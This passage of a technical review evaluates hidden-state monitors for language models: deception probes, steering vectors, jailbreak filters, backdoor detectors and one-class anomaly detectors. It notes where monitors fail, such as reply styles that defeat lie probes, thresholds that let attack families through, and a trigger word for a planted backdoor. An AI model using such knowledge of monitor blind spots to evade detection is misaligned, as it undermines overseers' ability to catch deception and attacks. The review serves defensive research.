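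These scores compare both groups with replies to a different prompt. Testing whether a probe detects the lie itself requires matched controls, meaning honest replies to prompts as similar as possible to those that produced the lies. Ying and colleagues built their dataset of agreeable lies from such pairs. The two prompts in a pair contain the same question and the same invented biography of the user, and differ only in which answer the user prefers. The model changes its own answer in one case and keeps it in the other. Probes trained on ordinary truths did little better than chance on these pairs, but a probe trained on the pairs themselves scored above 0.95. The hidden states therefore differ between the lies and their controls, but along a different direction from ordinary falsehood.

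In their other difficult dataset, the model is told to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie. A probe would score close to 0 if it tracked literal falsehood and close to 1 if it tracked violations of the instruction. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently.

Role-play causes the opposite error, in which a probe flags honest or harmless text. Natarajan and colleagues' default probe often flagged fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive when the prompt made the model a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies correctly classified the answer as honest. Zou and colleagues' immorality detector similarly responded to the phrase "use the gun" in harmless text.

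Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction-pair probes capture the intent to deceive. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5% and the choice among three layers explained 2.7%. This suggests that the facts matter little. But performance would also depend heavily on the instruction pair if the probes tracked its wording, so the result doesn't show whether they capture intent or wording.

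Good transfer between topics doesn't settle the question either. *Rift* (2026) reports that probes on the last token's state, at 70% depth in Qwen2.5-1.5B, transferred perfectly between lies about geography, science and history. But the study used only 12 facts per subject, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have detected the template that produced the lies. By contrast, the probes in *Caught in the Act* (2025), trained to detect deceptive arguments, were close to chance on a Qwen model of the same size, according to Kumar. Probes on Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters reached accuracies of 0.8 to 0.9.

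Kumar also asked the model to reply in different styles, such as sarcasm or pirate speech. For the 27B model, a probe at layer 27 of 62 fell from near-perfect to an average AUROC of 0.485 over eight styles. A probe at layer 34, with four of the styles added to its training data, scored 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the failure, but a probe at layer 34 trained without any extra styles already averaged about 0.92, so most of the recovery came with the change of layer. Probes at both layers were almost perfect on the original data, so those results did not predict that one would fail.

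The same problem affects the case for the last layers. In the 4B model, the layer with the highest score on the original data was 33 of 34, next to the output. But when Kumar resampled the data, the 95% interval for the best layer ran from layer 1 to layer 32. Nearly every layer had a close to perfect score, so the top-scoring layer is very weak evidence of where deception is easiest to detect.

### Changing the state along the direction

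Researchers can also test a direction by adding it to the hidden states while the model writes:

h′ = h + α · v

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. If v represents honesty in a form the model uses, adding it should make the replies more honest. In a small experiment by Zou and colleagues, adding the honesty vector made the model tell the truth about the world's highest mountain even when prompted to lie, and subtracting it made the model lie without being prompted to. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, adding a reading vector raised the accuracy of the 13B Llama-2 chat model from 35.9% to 42.4%.

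This rules out the possibility that the direction merely correlates with honesty without affecting what the model writes. It doesn't fully answer the objection about wording, because the vector came from the difference between two instructions. Adding the vector may have much the same effect as adding "be honest" to the prompt, and a monitor built on it could still respond mainly to such instructions.

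A direction can also be good at detecting lies but bad at steering the model. Ying and colleagues added directions at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how this changed the model's preference for correct over incorrect answers to factual questions. Domain-specific directions raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the incorrect answer's by about 5% on average. The general direction, the most useful kind for detection, lowered it by about 7%. The test used only factual questions, which may favour directions trained on facts, but the result suggests that steering and monitoring can require different directions.

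Removing directions one at a time shows how many carry the same information. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their domains, deleted its direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The first five directions, at right angles to each other, were accurate across the domains. The first was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. The phrase "the truth direction" is therefore misleading, because a probe could use any of several directions or a mixture of them.

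Comparing lies with honest replies in the same situations is a more informative test of a direction for monitoring than steering the model with it. An operator can use a direction that separates the two even if it has no influence on the model. A direction that steers the model perfectly is of little use for monitoring if it also activates whenever a user asks for a story about a liar.

### Combining directions from several layers

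In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) find directions at every layer and combine them. They train a separate predictor on the last token's state at each layer and extract one or more directions from each predictor. They then compute each state's position along its layer's directions and train a final classifier on all these numbers together. With one direction per layer, the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B give the classifier 32 inputs, whereas joining the full states would give it 131,072. The classifier uses the last layers along with the others, and the training data determines how much weight they get.

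The predictors at each layer can be linear, but Beaglehole and colleagues prefer a non-linear method called a recursive feature machine. It fits a smooth function f to the labels and computes the gradient of f at every training state, which is the direction in which a small change would raise the prediction most. It then averages the products of these gradients:

M = average of ∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ

The method then fits f again, using M to measure distances between states, and repeats the process. At the end, the main eigenvectors of M are the directions that most affect the prediction. If f were linear with weights w, its gradient would be w everywhere and M would yield the single direction w, as in an ordinary probe. The gradient of a nonlinear f varies between states, so M can yield several directions.

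The tests used labelled text, mostly to detect false or invented statements, so the results show how well the approach recognises such text, not whether it can detect when the model is lying. In the second column of results below, the directions come from false answers to questions and are tested on a broader collection of replies. All figures are accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

| Method | False answers | Transfer to general replies | FAVA dataset |
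|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, recursive feature machines with a linear final classifier | 93.7 | 84.6 | 68.4 |
| All layers, logistic regression throughout | 93.5 | 81.8 | 61.4 |
| Best single layer, recursive feature machine | 91.6 | 82.0 | 63.9 |
| Best single layer, logistic regression | 92.8 | 71.0 | 57.8 |
| LAT | 77.3 | 80.1 | 54.5 |

Combining layers improved logistic regression by less than one point on data like the training data, but by almost 11 points on the transfer test. That gain matters more than the raw accuracies suggest, because another method scored 67.3% on the transfer test while flagging almost nothing, which makes 71.0% a poor result. LAT was far behind on the false answers, but it lost no accuracy on the transfer test and beat the best single-layer logistic regression there.

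Combining layers didn't always help. When the task was to sort questions into six types likely to provoke false answers, a recursive feature machine on the best single layer was right 70.2% of the time, and the best combination of layers was right 66.7% of the time. But the test set had only 50 questions, and the difference is smaller than the variation between random splits of the data.

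## Classifiers trained on known abnormal examples

An operator who has collected jailbreaks can label each hidden state as normal or abnormal and train a classifier on the whole vectors to tell the two groups apart, without having to look for a general direction such as honesty. These classifiers often catch nearly all new examples of the kinds of attack they were trained on. Their performance on other kinds of attack depends on what they learned from the training examples.

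### The hidden state filter

The jailbreak filter by Qian and colleagues reads only the last layer. The model processes the prompt, and the filter decides whether to refuse before the model writes its first word. It takes the states of the last k prompt tokens, with t(1) for the final one, and joins them:

T = [t(k), 0, …, t(2), 0, t(1)]

Each 0 is a block of zeros as long as a hidden state, meant to help the classifier distinguish the tokens. In a standard network the blocks can't have any effect. A weight multiplied by zero contributes nothing, and the classifier already has separate weights for each token's coordinates. The filter then computes a score and refuses the prompt if the score is above 0.5:

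α = σ(w · T + b)

With k = 7 on Llama-2-7B, T contains 28,672 numbers, not counting the zeros.

The training data contains 6,000 harmful requests from two safety datasets and 6,000 ordinary instructions from another collection. For Mistral-7B, which has weaker safety training, Qian and colleagues also put some requests of both kinds inside jailbreak templates. They describe no such step for Llama 2, so its filter apparently had to detect jailbreaks after training only on plain requests.

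The tests of the filter covered six families of jailbreak: GCG, AutoDAN, ReNeLLM, DeepInception, ICA and GPTFuzz. Each family contained 100 prompts made from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, and a separate safety model classified the replies. Without a defence, between 56% and 98% of the attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded, depending on the family. With the filter, the rates were 8% for ReNeLLM, 4% for GCG and 0% for the other four. Most of the attacks on Llama 2 failed even without the filter, which reduced the highest success rate from 44% to 1%.

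Some simpler defences also did well. One of them blocks prompts with a high perplexity, which measures how improbable a text of N tokens is according to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token | earlier tokens))

This stopped every GCG prompt on both models, slightly better than the hidden state filter, but had no effect on the other five attack families. Another defence, which prompts the model itself to judge whether a text is harmful, left attack success rates of 2% to 28% on Mistral-7B and at most 6% on Llama 2. The hidden state filter therefore had its clearest advantage on Mistral-7B, against attacks written in fluent language.

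### A high AUROC with many missed attacks

Qian and colleagues also tried every value of k from 1 to 8. The AUROC hardly changed, but the success rates of some attacks changed a lot. The table shows the most affected attack family for each model.

| k | AUROC, Mistral-7B | ReNeLLM success, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Llama 2 | DeepInception success, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9990 | 3% | 0.9999 | 48% |
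| 2 | 0.9986 | 12% | 0.9994 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.9998 | 8% | 0.9994 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.9991 | 17% | 0.9998 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.9990 | 66% | 0.9999 | 58% |
| 6 | 0.9992 | 64% | 0.9997 | 60% |
| 7 | 0.9997 | 62% | 0.9999 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.9988 | 66% | 0.9997 | 66% |

Both results could hold if the filter ranks the prompts correctly but has the wrong threshold. Suppose every harmless prompt scores below 0.1, 34 of 100 attacks score 0.9, and the other 66 score 0.3. Every attack scores higher than every harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 1. A threshold of 0.5 would miss the 66 attacks that score 0.3, but a threshold of 0.2 would catch all 100.

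The AUROC data may instead have contained few or no ReNeLLM prompts. Qian and colleagues say only that they measured the AUROC on "safe datasets". If a share s of the abnormal examples scored no better than chance and the filter ranked the rest perfectly, the AUROC would be 1 − s/2. At an AUROC of 0.9986, at most 0.28% of the abnormal examples could therefore have scored that badly. Either ReNeLLM prompts were almost absent from the data, or the filter ranked them well and the threshold was too high. An operator would need more varied training data in the first case but only a new threshold in the second.

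The chat template may explain part of the pattern across k. The last four prompt tokens are always the same template tokens, so k = 5 is the first value at which the filter also reads the state of the user's last word. At k = 5, ReNeLLM's success rises from 17% to 66% on Mistral-7B, and DeepInception's rises from 3% to 58% on Llama 2. The filter may have learned how plain requests tend to end, which would not help with a request inside a longer story. But this doesn't explain the poor results on Llama 2 at k = 1 and 2, or the perfect one at k = 7.

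Some attacks also have higher success rates with a detector than without any defence. DeepInception succeeded 44% of the time against undefended Llama 2, but 66% of the time with the filter at k = 8. Another detector in the same comparison has a GCG success rate of 100% on Llama 2, compared with 38% for the undefended model. A filter that only refuses requests can't make the model comply more often, so the figures for detectors most likely count every prompt that gets past the detector, whether or not the model then complies. If so, they are miss rates, and comparing them with the undefended success rates makes the filter look worse than it is.

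Qian and colleagues do not describe any separate data for choosing k. Their main results for Mistral-7B match k = 3, which has the highest AUROC, so they could have chosen it without looking at the attacks. For Llama 2 they use k = 7, which ties on AUROC with k = 1 and k = 5. Those two values miss about half the DeepInception prompts, and k = 6 and k = 8 miss 60% or more. A single good value surrounded by bad ones may be luck, so the near-zero rates for Llama 2 need confirmation on new attacks.

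They also report no false-positive rate at the threshold of 0.5, and the AUROC can't supply one.

### AbnorDetector

AbnorDetector, by Zhou and colleagues, reads attention and feedforward outputs from many layers. It uses the layer ranking described earlier, which compares the average normal vector N(i) with the average abnormal vector A(i) at each layer i:

S(i) = N(i) · A(i) / (|N(i)| · |A(i)|)

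The detector keeps a fraction α of the attention outputs and a fraction β of the feedforward outputs, starting with the lowest S. In a 32-layer model with α = β = 0.25, it keeps eight of each.

A few very large coordinates can distort this ranking. If a layer's normal and abnormal averages are (1, 2) and (2, 1), their cosine similarity is 0.8. If another layer's averages have the same two coordinates plus a third that is 100 in both, their similarity is 0.9999. The second layer would rank far lower, even though its averages are just as far apart.

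The detector has two versions. The full version gives the classifier the selected outputs themselves, taken at the last input token. The lite version only counts the active neurons (coordinates above a threshold θ) in each selected output:

n(i) = number of coordinates j for which a(i, j) > θ

Zhou and colleagues set θ between 0.05 and 0.2, depending on the model. For Llama-2-7B with α = β = 0.5, the lite classifier receives 32 numbers. With half as many layers, the full classifier receives about 65,000 numbers if each output has 4,096 coordinates. Both versions use a small neural network with five layers, and there is a separate classifier for each of jailbreaks, false answers and backdoors.

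The differences between normal and abnormal prompts are spread over much of the model. Zhou and colleagues compared 100 ordinary queries with 100 GCG prompts in Llama 2 and counted the active neurons in each layer. Among the attention outputs, attacks activated many more neurons in layers 9, 18, 21, 23 and 28, including 13.2 times as many in layer 28. Ordinary queries activated more in layers 3, 10 and 24. The feedforward outputs differed most in layers 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10. None of the layers listed here is among the last three. The final selection of outputs also uses other attacks, so it may differ, but with α = β = 0.5 at least three quarters of the selected outputs must come from outside the last four layers.

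The ranking may matter less than this suggests. Halving the number of layers the full version uses, from a quarter of the outputs to an eighth, lowered its average accuracy on jailbreaks by at most 1.3 percentage points on any of the four models. If so few layers are enough, a random selection might also do well. Zhou and colleagues compare attention outputs with feedforward outputs, and large selections with small ones, but they don't compare ranked layers with random ones.

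### Accuracy and running time

The average accuracies in the first section (97.43% for jailbreaks, 82.69% for false answers and 91.96% for backdoors, over four Llama and Gemma models) appear to come from the lite version. When it uses a quarter of the layers, the full version averages about 99.5% on jailbreaks and 99.8% on backdoors, and between 88% and 92% on false answers, depending on the model.

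The jailbreak average gives equal weight to four sets of attacks and one set of ordinary queries, so a detector that flagged everything would score 80%. AbnorDetector's lite version wrongly flagged only between 1% and 4.3% of the ordinary queries, and its full version at most 1.7%. These rates are imprecise because the test included only 100 ordinary queries. A detector that flagged none of those 100 could still wrongly flag about 3% of ordinary queries in general.

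To test detection of false answers, Zhou and colleagues took questions from existing datasets and attached either a correct or an incorrect answer. The model didn't write these answers, so the test measures how well the detector recognises false text. Three of the four datasets also supply background information with the question. The full version scored 100% or close to it on one of these, Drowzee. On TruthfulQA, which supplies no background, it averaged only about 68%, and the lite version did little better than guessing. The researchers suggest that a false answer is easier to spot when it conflicts with information in the prompt. The TruthfulQA results are therefore the relevant ones for a user who asks a question without supplying any background.

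The backdoor test is also easier than it looks. In one of the two backdoors, the trigger is the word "BadMagic", and the classifier trains on 400 prompts with the trigger and 400 without it. An operator with those examples could catch every new prompt containing the trigger by searching for the word, without using hidden states. The comparison method, ONION, removes suspicious words without knowing the trigger in advance. At its strictest setting, it removed the triggers 87% of the time on average, but also deleted 22% of the words in the prompts. The experiment doesn't test whether AbnorDetector can recognise a trigger missing from its training data, an ability that would make it more useful.

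AbnorDetector adds little running time. Zhou and colleagues timed 1,000 prompts of 256 tokens each. Llama-2-7B took 52.9 seconds without the detector, and the detector added about 3.2 seconds, or 6%, when it used a quarter of the layers. Copying hidden states out of the model took most of the extra time, and the classifier itself took less than a tenth of a second. Using half the layers raised the overhead to nearly 12%. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the overhead was at most 1.6%, because the model takes almost ten times as long to run while the copying takes about the same time. The baseline of 53 milliseconds per prompt is too short to include writing a normal-length reply, so the overhead would be a smaller share of a full conversation.

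### Harmful content and unusual wording

AbnorDetector's jailbreak data changes two things at once:

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | Alpaca-GPT4, a set of everyday instructions | None |
| Jailbreak wording | None | Four sets of attacks |

A classifier could get a perfect score here by detecting either harm or jailbreak wording, so we can't tell from the high accuracies which it has learned. If it detects only the wording, it will block a novelist's elaborate role-play and let through a harmful request in plain English.

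The hidden state filter's data is better in this respect. The Llama 2 version trains on harmful and harmless requests, all in ordinary wording, so it can't succeed by detecting templates. For Mistral-7B, the data includes both harmful and harmless requests, each with and without added templates. But the harmful and harmless requests still come from different collections, which may differ in length, topic or phrasing.

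One extra sentence in the prompt can be enough to separate two sets of hidden states. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) show this in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, a later version of their paper on scientific abstracts. They gave several models the same questions with and without an instruction of about 15 tokens to think step by step. In the deeper layers, a linear boundary separated the hidden states for the two versions almost perfectly.

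The large number of coordinates can't explain this result. A linear boundary can usually separate randomly labelled points perfectly only if there are fewer than about two points per coordinate. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, the limit is about 8,200 points, and one of the question sets alone gives nearly 22,000.

Saglam and colleagues suggest that the added instruction makes replies more uniform, for example by making the model more likely to open with "Let's analyze". This would fit the last layers' role in choosing the next token. A last-layer detector can therefore respond strongly to a harmless formatting request if such requests are more common in one half of its training data.

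Removing the most obvious words wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In the experiment on scientific abstracts, the researchers masked rare words, which are often technical terms. Most pairs of fields remained easy to separate until the masking reached 50% to 60% on the researchers' frequency scale, apparently because sentence structure and the other words were enough. A jailbreak detector could similarly use the general style of its training prompts, even with all the alarming words removed.

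The layer at which a classifier succeeds doesn't show what it detects either. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues found that weak classifiers could distinguish malicious from normal prompts in early layers. They concluded that models learn ethical concepts in their initial training, before developers train them to refuse. But differences in vocabulary could also explain the classifiers' success, as they could for the early-layer jailbreak results described earlier.

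### A guardrail trained on all four kinds of prompt

Saglam and colleagues also trained a guardrail on data that fills all four cells of the table. It reads the last prompt token's state at the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B and sorts prompts into four classes by whether they are harmful and whether they have jailbreak wording. The training data comes from WildJailbreak, a collection of more than 260,000 prompts written by language models. Its plain harmless prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, and its harmless jailbreak-style prompts use the same kinds of framing as the real jailbreaks.

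The researchers report how the guardrail classified each kind of prompt in the test set. If an operator refuses everything in the two harmful classes, the refusal rates are:

| Test prompts | Number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain wording | 1,000 | 0% |
| Harmful, plain wording | 1,000 | 100% |
| Harmless, jailbreak wording | 210 | 26.2% |
| Harmful, jailbreak wording | 2,000 | 91.9% |

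The guardrail uses more than jailbreak wording, because it treats the last two groups very differently. But the wording still raises the false-refusal rate on harmless prompts from 0% to 26%. The harmless jailbreak-style group is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 32%.

The AUROC of 0.98 for separating harmful from harmless prompts over the whole test set hides this weakness, because most of the harmless prompts are plain ones, and the guardrail got all of those right. The share of refusals that would be correct in practice also depends on the mix of prompts. The test set has almost ten times as many real jailbreaks as harmless prompts that look like them. If these harmless prompts outnumbered the jailbreaks by ten to one, only about 26% of the guardrail's refusals in those two groups would be correct.

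The perfect scores on plain prompts are also somewhat suspect. Llama 3.1 8B itself refused 48 of the 1,000 plain harmless prompts, including a question about SpongeBob SquarePants's Facebook password. The guardrail may distinguish harmful from harmless prompts better than the model does, or the two sets of prompts may differ in some consistent way that has little to do with harm. Either way, putting the guardrail in front of the model wouldn't prevent those 48 refusals, because the model would still receive the prompts.

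Saglam and colleagues compared the guardrail with Llama Guard 3, a separate language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The guardrail refused more of the harmful prompts, and they estimate that it cut harmful replies by more than half. It has 13.9 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for Llama Guard, although it also needs the hidden states of the main model. The comparison on WildJailbreak favours the guardrail, which was trained on prompts from the same collection. They also tested it on 400 harmful prompts from another collection, HarmBench. HarmBench has no harmless prompts, so this test doesn't measure how often the guardrail would refuse harmless prompts in unfamiliar data.

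### Comparing with the text alone

The simplest control is to train a text classifier on the same prompts, with the same training and test split. This classifier has no access to hidden states and might count words and short phrases. If it does as well as the hidden-state detector, the result is not evidence that the model's internal processing adds anything. Wang and colleagues, whose probes flagged the question about killing a Python process, found that such classifiers performed about as well as the probes.

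An even simpler baseline would use only prompt length. In the WildJailbreak training data, plain prompts average 15 tokens if harmless and 19 if harmful, while jailbreak-style prompts average 155 if harmless and 186 if harmful. The guardrail distinguished plain from jailbreak-style prompts with 99.2% accuracy, but a length cutoff might come close. Separating harmful from harmless prompts of the same style is a more informative test, because length is much less useful there.

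A hidden-state detector and a text classifier can score equally on familiar data without having learned the same thing. The hidden-state detector may do better on a new attack, because the model may represent two differently worded requests similarly. Evaluators should therefore also run the text classifier on the tests with matched wording and new attack families. If it scores as well as the hidden-state detector on those tests, an operator has little reason to collect hidden states.

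### Matching the wording

In a matched test, harmful and harmless prompts are as similar as possible in everything except the request. For plain prompts, researchers can rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with a similar length and structure. For jailbreaks, they can put a harmless request into the same template as the harmful one. They can then measure accuracy separately for each template, so that telling templates apart doesn't raise the detector's accuracy.

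Before building their filter, Qian and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-3.5 write a harmless version of each, keeping the lengths similar (15 and 17 tokens on average). They plotted the final-layer states of each prompt's last token along the two directions of greatest variation. The two groups were clearly separated in three safety-trained models, but not in WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, which had no safety training.

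This is better evidence than a high accuracy on unmatched data. All four models received the same prompts, so wording alone can't explain why only three separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The result suggests that training a model to refuse makes harmful requests stand out more in its last layer. But the uncensored model also differs from the others in size and origin, and a two-dimensional plot can miss a separation along other directions. Qian and colleagues used the matched prompts only for this exploratory work and trained the filter on the unmatched collections.

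The source of the prompts can also matter. WildJailbreak used different combinations of language models to write its harmful and harmless jailbreak-style prompts, and each model may phrase prompts differently. A better-matched set would use the same model and instructions for both, changing only the request.

### Holding out whole attack families

Researchers can train a detector on all the attack families except one, test it on the missing family, and repeat this for each family. If they split the data randomly instead, the detector could succeed by recognising templates it had already seen. The test of the hidden state filter for Llama 2 was stricter if the filter's training data really contained no jailbreaks, because all six families were then new to it. For most values of k, the filter missed a large share of the prompts from at least one family.

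Near the end of their paper, Zhou and colleagues test AbnorDetector on two collections that its jailbreak classifier had not seen, MASTERKEY and WildJailbreak. The accuracies are:

| Model | MASTERKEY, lite | MASTERKEY, full | WildJailbreak, lite | WildJailbreak, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.5% | 99.5% | 86% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.5% | 100% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98% | 100% | 71% | 100% |
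| Gemma 7B | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 100% |

The lite version averaged 98% on familiar data but fell to 71% on the largest model, a drop that could not be predicted from the average. The full version transferred better, so the activations seem to contain useful information that the neuron counts leave out.

However, a new collection of attacks doesn't always contain new kinds of attack. The training data included JailBreakV, which covers templates and persuasion, and WildJailbreak's prompts combine tactics that real users have tried, so some of the tactics probably overlap. Leaving a whole family of attacks out of the original training data would show more clearly whether the classifier can detect new kinds.

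The results also don't show whether the detector can tell attacks from harmless prompts, because Zhou and colleagues don't say whether the two tests included any harmless prompts. If the tests contained only attacks, a classifier that flagged anything unlike Alpaca-GPT4 could score 100%. Liu and colleagues' detector had this problem with unfamiliar texts for one model. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. Running AbnorDetector on those, with the threshold unchanged, would show how much its detections depend on wording.

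## Detectors trained only on normal behaviour

A classifier needs examples of what it is supposed to catch, and an operator can't collect examples of an attack that nobody has invented. A one-class detector avoids this problem by learning what normal hidden states look like and scoring each new state by how far it departs from them. The operator needs only a sample of ordinary use and a threshold, but the sample doesn't show which departures matter.

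### Distance from normal

The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance. Let μ be the average of the normal hidden states and Σ their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair. The distance of a new state x is:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have mean zero and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance. But 2 is one standard deviation for the first coordinate and four for the second, so the points' Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4.

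Standardising each coordinate would give the same result here. The Mahalanobis distance gives a different result when coordinates are correlated. If two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the point (1, 1) scores about 1.0 and the point (1, −1) scores about 4.5. Each coordinate is one standard deviation from its mean in both points, but the second point scores higher because one coordinate is high and the other low, when they usually rise and fall together.

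*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) detects odd language by fitting a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the vectors at each layer. Under this distribution, a low probability corresponds exactly to a high Mahalanobis distance. The method can fail when normal use is varied. If people ask about both cooking and programming, the states may form two clusters, and a single Gaussian would give the highest probability to the empty space between them. Researchers working on classifiers often fit a separate centre for each class, but a chat model has no obvious classes. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version without class labels was competitive in most settings.

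### Too few examples for the covariance

For hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Fifty normal examples can vary around their average along at most 49 independent directions. The estimated variance along the other 4,047 is zero, so inverting the matrix would mean dividing by zero. A new normal reply will almost certainly differ slightly from the average along some of those 4,047 directions, and it would count as infinitely abnormal.

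Shrinkage solves this by mixing the estimate with a simpler matrix:

Σ′ = (1 − λ) · Σ + λ · v · I

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and λ is between 0 and 1. If v is 1 and λ is 0.2, a direction with an estimated variance of zero gets a variance of 0.2. A deviation of 1 along that direction alone then gives a score of about 2.2 instead of infinity. A larger λ is safer with little data, but it treats all directions more alike, so the distance loses some of its usefulness. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates a suitable λ from the data.

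Dimension reduction, such as principal component analysis, instead keeps a few dozen directions, so a few hundred examples are enough. A third option is to ignore the covariances and estimate only the 4,096 variances, which gives the diagonal Mahalanobis distance.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, combine the diagonal distance with shrinkage. From 200 ordinary prompts, they:

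1. take each layer's update to the last prompt token, meaning the difference between its hidden states before and after the layer;
2. compute the diagonal Mahalanobis distance of each update, which gives one score per layer;
3. fit a second Mahalanobis distance to these scores, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage;
4. score each calibration prompt with a second stage fitted to the other 199, and set the threshold so that 10% of these scores exceed it.

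The second stage has only 28 to 48 inputs, depending on the model, so fitting it with 200 examples is much more practical than it would be with whole hidden states. It can also flag an unusual combination of layer scores when no single score is extreme. In the backdoor tests, each model's average false-positive rate on new ordinary prompts was between 12% and 16%, above the intended 10%. The researchers attribute the excess to the small calibration set.

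### One late layer or all layers

Min and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the third layer from the end, so their study is a direct test of reading late layers. They prepared 14 backdoored versions of each of four models. The table shows the average share of attacks each detector missed and its average false-positive rate.

| Model | Missed, third-from-last layer | Missed, all layers | False positives, third-from-last layer | False positives, all layers |
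|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

The late layer was enough for Gemma but not for Qwen2.5 7B, where it missed 70% of the attacks that used one of the backdoors. Using all layers raised the false-positive rate in every model. A looser threshold could therefore explain the small gain on Qwen2.5 14B, but not the gain on Qwen2.5 7B, where the false-positive rate rose by just over one percentage point.

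The best single layer for detecting a backdoor was in the last third of the model for 11 of Gemma's 14 backdoors but only 4 of Llama's. Jailbreaks with gibberish suffixes or an elaborate role-playing template were easiest to detect in the first few layers, while plainly worded harmful requests were easiest to detect in the middle layers. Min and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring every layer. An operator who expects only one kind of attack might do well with a single layer, but would need examples of that attack to choose the layer.

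### One-class support vector machines

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal examples without assuming that they follow a Gaussian distribution. In its most common form, it adds up a new state's similarity to selected training examples x(i):

f(x) = Σ α(i) · exp(−γ · |x − x(i)|²) − ρ

The weights α(i) are never negative, γ controls how quickly similarity decreases with distance, and ρ is the cutoff. The machine flags x if f(x) is below zero. Training gives a positive weight only to examples on or outside the boundary, and the researcher limits the share of training examples that may fall outside.

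Suppose a state is a single number and the only two normal examples are 0 and 2, each with a weight of 0.5. With γ = 0.25, the cutoff is 0.68. The point 1 has a total similarity of 0.78, so it counts as normal, while the point 4 has a similarity of 0.19, so the machine flags it. With γ = 1, the cutoff falls to 0.51, but the similarity of the point 1 falls to 0.37. The normal region has split into two separate parts, and the machine now flags the point 1 even though it is halfway between two normal examples. Choosing γ well is hard without any abnormal examples to test it on.

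Pan applied this method to Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B and called it representation engineering, although it looks for a region of normal states instead of a direction. Pan fitted a separate machine to each layer using 20 statements about machine learning, then repeated the experiment with AI safety as the normal topic. Pan chose the threshold using another 20 examples, half of them off-topic, so the detector depended on some abnormal examples. Pan then tested the detector on a final 20, again half off-topic.

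Several layers scored very well and others did not. These results show that the method can work, but there are too few examples to measure how well it works. A layer that catches all ten off-topic questions could plausibly have a true detection rate of only about 75%. Pan's charts are also weak evidence about which layer to use, because the best of dozens of layers may have scored highest by chance.

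### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a vector into a shorter one and then tries to rebuild the original. Researchers train it on normal hidden states only, and use the rebuilding error as the anomaly score:

error(x) = |x − decode(encode(x))|²

Suppose normal states have two coordinates that are always equal, such as (1, 1) and (3, 3). One number is enough to describe each state, so a linear autoencoder can compress and rebuild them perfectly. It would rebuild (3, −3) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 18. But it would also rebuild (30, 30) perfectly, even though that point is far from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance would flag (30, 30), which is one reason to use both methods.

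*SafetyNet* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) compared several such detectors on two models with planted backdoors, each of which produced harmful or hostile text when a particular word appeared in the prompt. The detectors learned from normal prompts and read the last token's state at layer 9 of 32. The researchers chose that layer by examining triggered prompts, so this choice did use abnormal examples. In the table, "caught" is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flagged (accuracy in the paper). The variational autoencoder is a version of the autoencoder that encodes each state as a probability distribution.

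| Detector | Llama 2 7B, caught | Llama 2 7B, AUROC | Llama 3 8B, caught | Llama 3 8B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 99% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Autoencoder | 100% | 0.91 | 100% | 0.76 |
| Variational autoencoder | 100% | 0.90 | 92% | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 0.63 | 100% | 0.89 |
| Any detector fires | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.66 |

The perfect catch rates came with many false alarms. By the same reasoning as for the deception probes, an AUROC of 0.76 on Llama 3 means the autoencoder flagged at least about 24% of normal prompts. For the combination of detectors, the minimum is about 34%. But the combination outputs only yes or no, and if Chaudhary and Barez computed its AUROC from those outputs, it flagged about 68% of normal prompts.

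No single score did best on both models. The Mahalanobis distance was the worst on Llama 2 by AUROC and the best on Llama 3. An operator without abnormal examples could not have known which score to trust.

### Trajectories across layers

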